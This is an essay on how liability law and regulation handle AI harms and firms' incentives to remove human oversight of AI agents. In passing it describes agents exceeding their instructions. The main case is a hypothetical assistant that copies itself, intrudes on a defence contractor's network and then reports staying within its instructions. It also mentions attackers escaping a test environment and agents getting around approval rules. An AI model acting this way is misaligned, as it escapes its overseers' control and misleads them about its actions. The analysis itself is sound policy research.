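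The only national commitment companies have made is voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal said companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The nuclear industry's own inspectors were backed by an insurer that could refuse to cover a plant, but the accord's signatories face nothing comparable.

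### Rules that start at a catastrophe

Several of these proposals apply only above a threshold of harm. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that uses almost the same threshold as SB 3444 but with the opposite consequence. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months, according to the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

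The table shows what a developer would owe for 99 and 100 deaths in a biological attack, assuming that victims can prove their case and that the developer was not reckless and met SB 3444's publication conditions.

| | Ordinary negligence | SB 3444 | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer, 99 deaths | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Careful developer, 100 deaths | Nothing | Nothing | Full harm |
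| Careless developer, 99 deaths | Full harm | Full harm | Full harm |
| Careless developer, 100 deaths | Full harm | Nothing | Full harm |

Under SB 3444, a careless developer whose harm fell just short of the bill's threshold would have been better off if one more person had died. Even a liability cap doesn't have this effect, because the developer still pays up to the limit. The model bill increases what the developer owes at the threshold, and strict liability also gives a careful developer a reason to consider whether to release an AI model at all.

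Strict liability alone doesn't solve the problem of harm that exceeds a developer's assets, and the institute's summary of the bill mentions no compulsory insurance. The bill would make more money available to victims by holding every frontier developer in the chain liable for the whole loss. If a small company adapted a large company's model and the result caused a catastrophe, victims could collect from the large company. Developers that release a model for anyone to download would also be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving it.

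The bill would void contracts that make customers cover a frontier developer's losses. The clause responds to an existing practice. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can't stop people outside the contract from suing the provider, but they can pass the cost of those suits to a company with less money and less knowledge of the model.

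Weil's plan, by contrast, would charge developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts could not do this under a rule that starts at 100 deaths. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that leading developers had disclosed by early November caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. Neither SB 3444 nor the model bill would therefore have changed what victims of those incidents could claim.

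Anthropic's draft uses a threshold differently, because Commerce could act before the harm occurs. But the risk has to be foreseeable and imminent, and has to involve more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A model almost certain to do $1.1 billion of damage next week would qualify. Weil's hypothetical system has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so its expected harm is higher, at $2 billion, but a judge might well find that a 0.2% chance was not imminent.

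The main duties in the state laws and Anthropic's framework also depend on company size. They apply to developers with more than $500 million of revenue or, under Anthropic's framework, more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research. This spares small companies compliance costs and reaches the developers most likely to build the most dangerous models, but in theory poorer companies need rules most.

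Illinois requires smaller developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but not to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. A start-up with a dangerous model but little revenue would therefore face the lightest rules, and would also have the least reason to fear a lawsuit.

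## What the framework implies for handing decisions to AI

Most of the new laws apply to companies that build AI models. A bank, power company or ministry that uses those models decides separately how much to delegate to them. Delegation to AI means handing a decision or task that people controlled to an AI system that acts without approval of each step.

In Shavell's terms, handing decisions to AI is mostly a choice of activity level. A court applying a negligence rule can ask whether a firm tested its system and limited what the system could access. It is unlikely to ask whether the firm should have kept a person in the job, just as it is unlikely to ask whether a driver needed to make the trip. Even a careful firm will therefore tend to delegate too much.

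### A $50 million saving

Suppose a firm employs people who check what its AI system is about to do. Removing them would save $50 million a year but add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster that does $5 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society of removing them is $500 million a year, ten times the saving, so the firm should keep them.

The firm has $500 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being sued after a disaster. Under strict liability it expects to pay 1/10,000 × 50% × $500 billion, or $25 million a year. It removes the checkers and comes out $25 million ahead.

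If a suit were certain, the firm's expected payment would rise to $50 million, which only matches the saving. Its expected loss would also be $50 million if a disaster would destroy its business without any lawsuit, because it has only $500 billion to lose. Its expected payment would reach the full $500 million only if it owned $5 trillion and a suit were certain.

Now suppose the firm could remove checkers from four separate operations, each with the same extra risk.

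| Yearly saving | Expected harm per year | Best for society | Choice under strict liability | Choice under negligence, if courts accept that the firm was careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | $500 million | Delegate | Delegate | Delegate |
| $200 million | $500 million | Keep checkers | Delegate | Delegate |
| $50 million | $500 million | Keep checkers | Delegate | Delegate |
| $10 million | $500 million | Keep checkers | Keep checkers | Delegate |

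Society gains $100 million a year if the firm delegates only the top operation, but it loses $650 million a year under strict liability and $1.14 billion a year under negligence.

Competition strengthens the incentive to remove the checkers. If a rival removes its own and cuts its prices, a firm that keeps them might lose another $40 million a year in profit. Removing them is then worth $90 million a year, so even the certainty of a suit costing $50 million a year no longer stops the firm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) predict in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this pressure will apply across the whole economy, and that companies insisting on strict human oversight will lose to those that give it up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis for the Australian government, also predicts that fully automated arrangements will win on speed and efficiency. However,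 a firm that automates carelessly could lose customers if they find out.

Bankruptcy comes only after a disaster, too late to prevent it. If 20 firms remove their checkers, the chance that any of them causes the disaster within ten years is about 2%. If none does, each saves $500 million over the decade, and competitors that kept their checkers look badly run. If the disaster does happen, the $5 trillion is lost, one firm goes bankrupt, and the 19 others that took the same risk remain.

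### Three ways delegation can do harm

An AI agent may cause an accident that can be traced to it. Many firms' systems may fail together because they depend on the same model. People may also slowly lose control of important decisions, or the skill to resume making them, without anyone doing anything wrong. The table applies Shavell's four determinants, and irreversibility, to each of these harms.

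| | One agent's accident | Many systems failing together | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the injurer pay? | Often, unless the operator is small or the harm huge | Rarely, since every claim arrives at once | There is no injurer to bill |
| Would anyone sue? | Yes, if they can find out whose agent it was | Some would, but blame is spread along the supply chain | No |
| Who knows the risk? | The operator and the developer | No single firm, though a regulator could collect the facts | Nobody can measure it yet |
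| Which system costs less to run? | Courts, since accidents are few | Rules, given the size of the harm | Unclear, since limits cost something every day |
| Can people undo it? | Usually | In part | Perhaps not |

Tracing an AI agent can be harder than tracing a person. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI calls because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and each surviving system reports that it stayed within its instructions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is uncertain whether liability law is adequate, because responsibility is split among developers, application builders,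 deployers and users, and because agents run with less supervision.

Once a victim has found the operator, existing law is more useful. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that a defendant generally has to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Published incidents have already shown agents exceeding their instructions, so an operator can't easily argue that such behavior was unforeseeable.

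**Many systems failing together.** Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI systems built on the same model to run their wards, and a faulty update has a 1% chance each year of disabling all of them. If one hospital's system fails alone, the harm is $100 million, because other hospitals take its patients. If all of them fail, the patients have nowhere to go and the harm is $1 billion per hospital, or $1 trillion in all. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, ten times what it would be if each hospital had the same 1% risk but failed alone.

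Each hospital could keep trained staff and paper procedures as a fallback for $2 million a year. If the fallback cut the harm of a joint failure to $200 million per hospital, it would cost $2 billion a year in total and save $8 billion. But a hospital with $100 million of assets would go bankrupt after the failure with or without a fallback, so it saves nothing by having one and doesn't pay for it.

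*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how an update to a base model can carry new errors into the products built on it. The companies selling those products may not know about the change or be able to reverse it, so everyone in the supply chain can blame someone else.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million and sued, and CrowdStrike replied that its contract capped its liability at a few million dollars.

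Causation is also a problem after a shared failure, because each hospital can argue that its patients would have had nowhere else to go whatever it did. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) points to two legal tools. A court can count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm, and it can hold several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible loss. These tools raise the chance of a successful suit, but each hospital still has only $100 million in assets.

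**Gradual loss of control.** Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers, so they pay wages that workers can spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to respond to them less. If AI systems did most of the work, people could keep the right to vote while losing much of the influence that has made governments respond to them.

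This process can happen without anyone being careless. A firm that replaces its purchasing managers with a cheaper and more accurate system has breached no duty, and no court could say what share of a society's lost influence it caused. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI cases in US federal court opinions, finds that even ordinary risks and near misses are unlikely to be litigated, because a plaintiff normally has to show a concrete injury. People may also be unable to reverse the handover later. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to do more of the drafting and interpreting of laws, and they warn that a government with automated security forces could suppress protests before they had any effect.

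Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist long before this. He objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out social conflict, political movements and changes of opinion. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, where people still decide whether to walk through.

This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the outcome as settled, though Jedlička offers historical parallels rather than evidence about AI. It's a weaker argument against regulation, because passing laws is one of the main ways people resist a technology. Rules on delegation are likely to come anyway if he is right, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, those rules will be easier to pass early than late.

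### Who should pay when the agent owns nothing

An AI agent has no money of its own, so if it causes an accident, nobody will pay for the harm unless the person or firm that put it to work (the principal) or the developer that built it does. The AI itself could pay if the law let it own property.

Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, studies a principal who hires a human agent to prevent accidents and can't see how hard the agent tries. An older result held that it doesn't matter how a regulator divides a fine between them, because they can undo the division in their own contract. This is true if the principal must ensure that the agent can pay. Pommey drops this assumption and finds that placing any share of the fine on an agent who may be insolvent reduces the care taken.

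Suppose the fine is $100 million and the agent owns $10 million. If the regulator fines only the principal, the two together stand to lose $100 million. If it splits the fine evenly, they stand to lose $60 million, because the agent can pay only $10 million of his $50 million share. If the agent is an AI that owns nothing, the principal stands to lose $50 million under an even split and nothing if the regulator fines only the AI, so the principal should bear the whole fine.

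Pommey finds an exception when the agent has most of the bargaining power, because fining only the principal can then lead to too much care. The model assumes that the regulator cares only about preventing accidents and that penalties always come after the harm. The main result also depends on the principal being able to pay. In a second version, where two partners share responsibility and either might be insolvent, the best split is nearly equal, with more on the richer partner.

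The second version is closer to a small company that runs an agent built by a large developer. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI start-ups that give legal advice as a classic judgment-proof problem. If a start-up with $20 million causes $1 billion of harm, victims can collect most of their loss only if the developer is also liable. The developer didn't decide to remove the start-up's human lawyers, but it can charge customers without human lawyers more or refuse them access. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, would put liability on whoever can best prevent the harm. That will sometimes be the operator, which decides what the agent can access, and sometimes the developer, which knows how the model tends to fail.

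Agency law can reward operators for not controlling their agents, because an operator's responsibility often depends on how much control it had, a point Blycha and colleagues credit to the legal scholar Noam Kolt. Strict liability for operators would remove that reward. Blycha and colleagues call it an open question and warn that firms unable to manage or insure the exposure might stop using agents. That could be a loss where the possible harm is modest. But in the $50 million example, the firm is far from too cautious even under strict liability.

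Some harm may have no principal behind it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* mentions agents set up to act for themselves, and agents that keep running after the person they worked for has died. Arbel and colleagues add that a principal may be abroad, dead or bankrupt, and that even a careful one can't watch every decision an agent makes. They compare the agent to a shop employee who commits a murder. Holding the shop liable sometimes helps, but the law also has to reach the employee.

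Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name, and a digital certificate would link each of its actions to the corporation. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve any goal, so they would try not to lose them to damages. They say this doesn't require an AI to feel fear, only to behave in ways that tend to achieve its goals. They also expect badly run A-corps to lose their money and disappear, leaving the well-run ones.

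This could work for small, frequent harms. In a catastrophe, an A-corp may have too few assets to pay for the damage, like a tanker company with one ship, and the badly run ones would disappear only after the disaster. Arbel and colleagues expect customers to check how much money an A-corp has, but they accept that a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot do so beforehand. They would make registration compulsory for AI agents that take significant public actions. Registration would have to come with an insurance or minimum-asset requirement.

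*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes a similar company under EU law. Its response to the objection that this would shield the people behind the company is that courts could pierce the corporate veil. However, the owners may be bankrupt too, as at Edenville.

### Rules made before anything goes wrong

Each rule on delegation would prevent some of these harms and do little about others.

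| Rule | One agent's accident | Many systems failing together | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve irreversible acts | Prevents some | Prevents few | Slows it |
| Firms must keep a manual fallback | Limits the damage | Limits the damage most | Preserves skills |
| Agents need a licence | Excludes the least safe | Helps only if it limits reliance on one model | Does little |
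| New versions go to a few users first | Reveals some faults | Reveals many shared faults | Does nothing |

**Human approval.** The EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Developers must also make overseers aware that they may trust the system too much. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. They won't require anyone to approve each step, and an agent that runs a company's purchasing may not count as high-risk.

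People overseeing AI often miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists reading mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. The radiologists read one scan at a time, whereas someone who approves 200 requests each working day, of which one a year is dangerous, has to notice one request in about 50,000.

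Human approval can still be worth its cost when the possible harm is enormous. The checkers in the $50 million example are worth $500 million a year if they cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, so they would break even if they were only a tenth as effective. For an agent that handles refunds, a checker who misses nine errors in ten is probably not worth the cost.

Requiring approval only for irreversible acts, such as deleting records or making large payments, gives the checker fewer requests and more time for each. But a disaster can result from a series of steps that each look harmless. An approval rule also can't stop an agent that can get around it, as the Hugging Face attackers got out of their test environment.

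**Manual fallback.** A manual fallback needs people who can still do the work. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for finding growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found such growths in 28% of examinations before the tool was introduced, and in 22% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

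Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and workers may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to replace it. A fallback rule would therefore have to require regular practice without the system, as airlines require of their pilots, as well as written instructions.

**Licences.** Zhang and Xu study a narrow licensing question, namely who decides whether a customer's AI agent may use the customer's account on a platform such as an online shop. If the platform can refuse, customers and agent makers invest too little in useful automation. If the customer decides, the agent maker has too little reason to prevent security and privacy harms to others. They propose certified delegation, under which the platform must admit any agent that meets checkable conditions, such as the customer's explicit permission, a way to withdraw it, and records that an auditor can inspect.

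The numerical results come from assumed values, not from data on real disputes, but the design is still a useful middle course between banning delegation and leaving it to the firm. Licensing each agent wouldn't reveal how many hospitals depend on one model, and no hospital has a reason to find out on its own, so the regulator would have to ask about that separately.

**Staged release.** Suppose the developer in the hospital example sends each update to 50 hospitals first. If the fault shows up there nine times out of ten, it usually does $5 billion of harm instead of $1 trillion, and the expected harm falls from $10 billion a year to about $1 billion. The other hospitals get the update a little later, and the developer learns something in the meantime. Staged release would not catch a fault that stays hidden until every hospital has the update, and only the fallback would help in that case.

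### Objections to limiting delegation

Regulators can't say how much delegation to AI is too much. They can still write rules listing the payments or deletions that need approval, but the lack of a known limit is a serious problem for regulating the gradual loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and how hard new laws are for people to understand. They leave open the question of when the loss becomes critical. A government could start collecting these figures now without deciding on a limit.

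Rules also prevent useful delegation. If 100 firms each have to keep human checkers at $50 million a year, the rule costs $5 billion. If only five of them carry the 1-in-10,000 risk, it prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm, half of what it costs. A rule for those five alone would prevent the same harm for $250 million. An AI system may make fewer mistakes than the person it replaces, in which case requiring a person would cause accidents. Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits sacrifice value, and that firms will try harder to evade them the more value they sacrifice. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps.

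Kulveit and colleagues also propose higher taxes on AI revenue, partly to pay for human participation in important industries. A corrective tax of this kind would not require lawsuits, but its rate would be a guess because nobody can estimate the harm from handing one more decision to AI. Arbel and colleagues also suggest taxation, arguing that if A-corps grew too powerful, governments could tax their assets and redistribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that relies on taxes from AI companies and distributes the proceeds has less need of its citizens, who then have less power over it.

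Other countries may not adopt the same rule. Suppose keeping checkers at 20 firms in one country costs $1 billion a year and prevents $10 billion of expected harm worldwide. If a fifth of that harm would have fallen at home, the country avoids $2 billion of expected harm and should adopt the rule even if nobody else does. This no longer holds if customers move to foreign firms that have removed their checkers, because the rule then only moves the danger abroad.

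Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that national liability law has the same difficulty with AI harms that cross borders, since victims face foreign courts and different standards of compensation. Tran considers shared compensation funds, such as those for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, but doubts that rival states would agree on binding ones for AI. Such states have sometimes agreed on narrower matters, as in November 2024, when the American and Chinese presidents both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

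### When governments delegate

Governments have many of the same reasons as firms to delegate decisions to AI, and Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic rivalry to push them further. Governments are better able than firms to pay damages, because they can raise taxes. But in the United States, people can't sue the federal government for most policy choices that involve an official's judgment, and when someone does win, taxpayers pay and the official who removed the human check usually doesn't.

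Blycha and colleagues give Australia's Robodebt scheme as an example of automated decisions causing large-scale harm. From 2015 the government used software to compare welfare recipients' payments with their average yearly income, and it sent hundreds of thousands of them demands for money that many did not owe. Officials had previously checked such cases by hand. The government stopped using this method in 2019, agreed in 2020 to refund about A$720 million, and later settled a class action that included A$112 million in compensation.

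The victims could sue because each had a letter demanding a specific sum, but people harmed by an automated intelligence or military system may never learn that it exists. The only practical check on those systems is a law that binds the government in advance and lets auditors or legislators see secret records. The government would be writing rules for itself, which is a reason to make the auditors independent, but that doesn't make lawsuits more likely to work.

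Automating the work of officials and soldiers also removes their ability to refuse an unlawful order, a safeguard that no statute created. Kulveit and colleagues count this ability among the reasons that even harsh governments have had limits. Requiring a person to approve an arrest or the use of force would preserve some of this safeguard, but only if the person has time to think and can refuse without being punished.

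### Where liability does better

Liability is still the better tool for most everyday decisions handed to AI. An online shop that lets an AI agent answer complaints knows more about the agent's mistakes than a regulator does, can usually pay for them, and is easy for the customer to identify.

Strict liability can also work for quite large harms if the operator is rich. Suppose a firm with $500 billion could save $50 million a year by removing the people who check its AI's decisions, but doing so would add a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a disaster costing $400 billion. The expected harm is $400 million a year. Even if the firm has only a 50% chance of being sued, it expects to pay $200 million a year, so it keeps the checkers. If the disaster would cost $20 billion, the expected harm is $20 million a year, and the firm rightly removes them. The regulator wouldn't have to estimate the savings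 or the expected harm. Under a negligence rule, the firm might remove the checkers in both cases.
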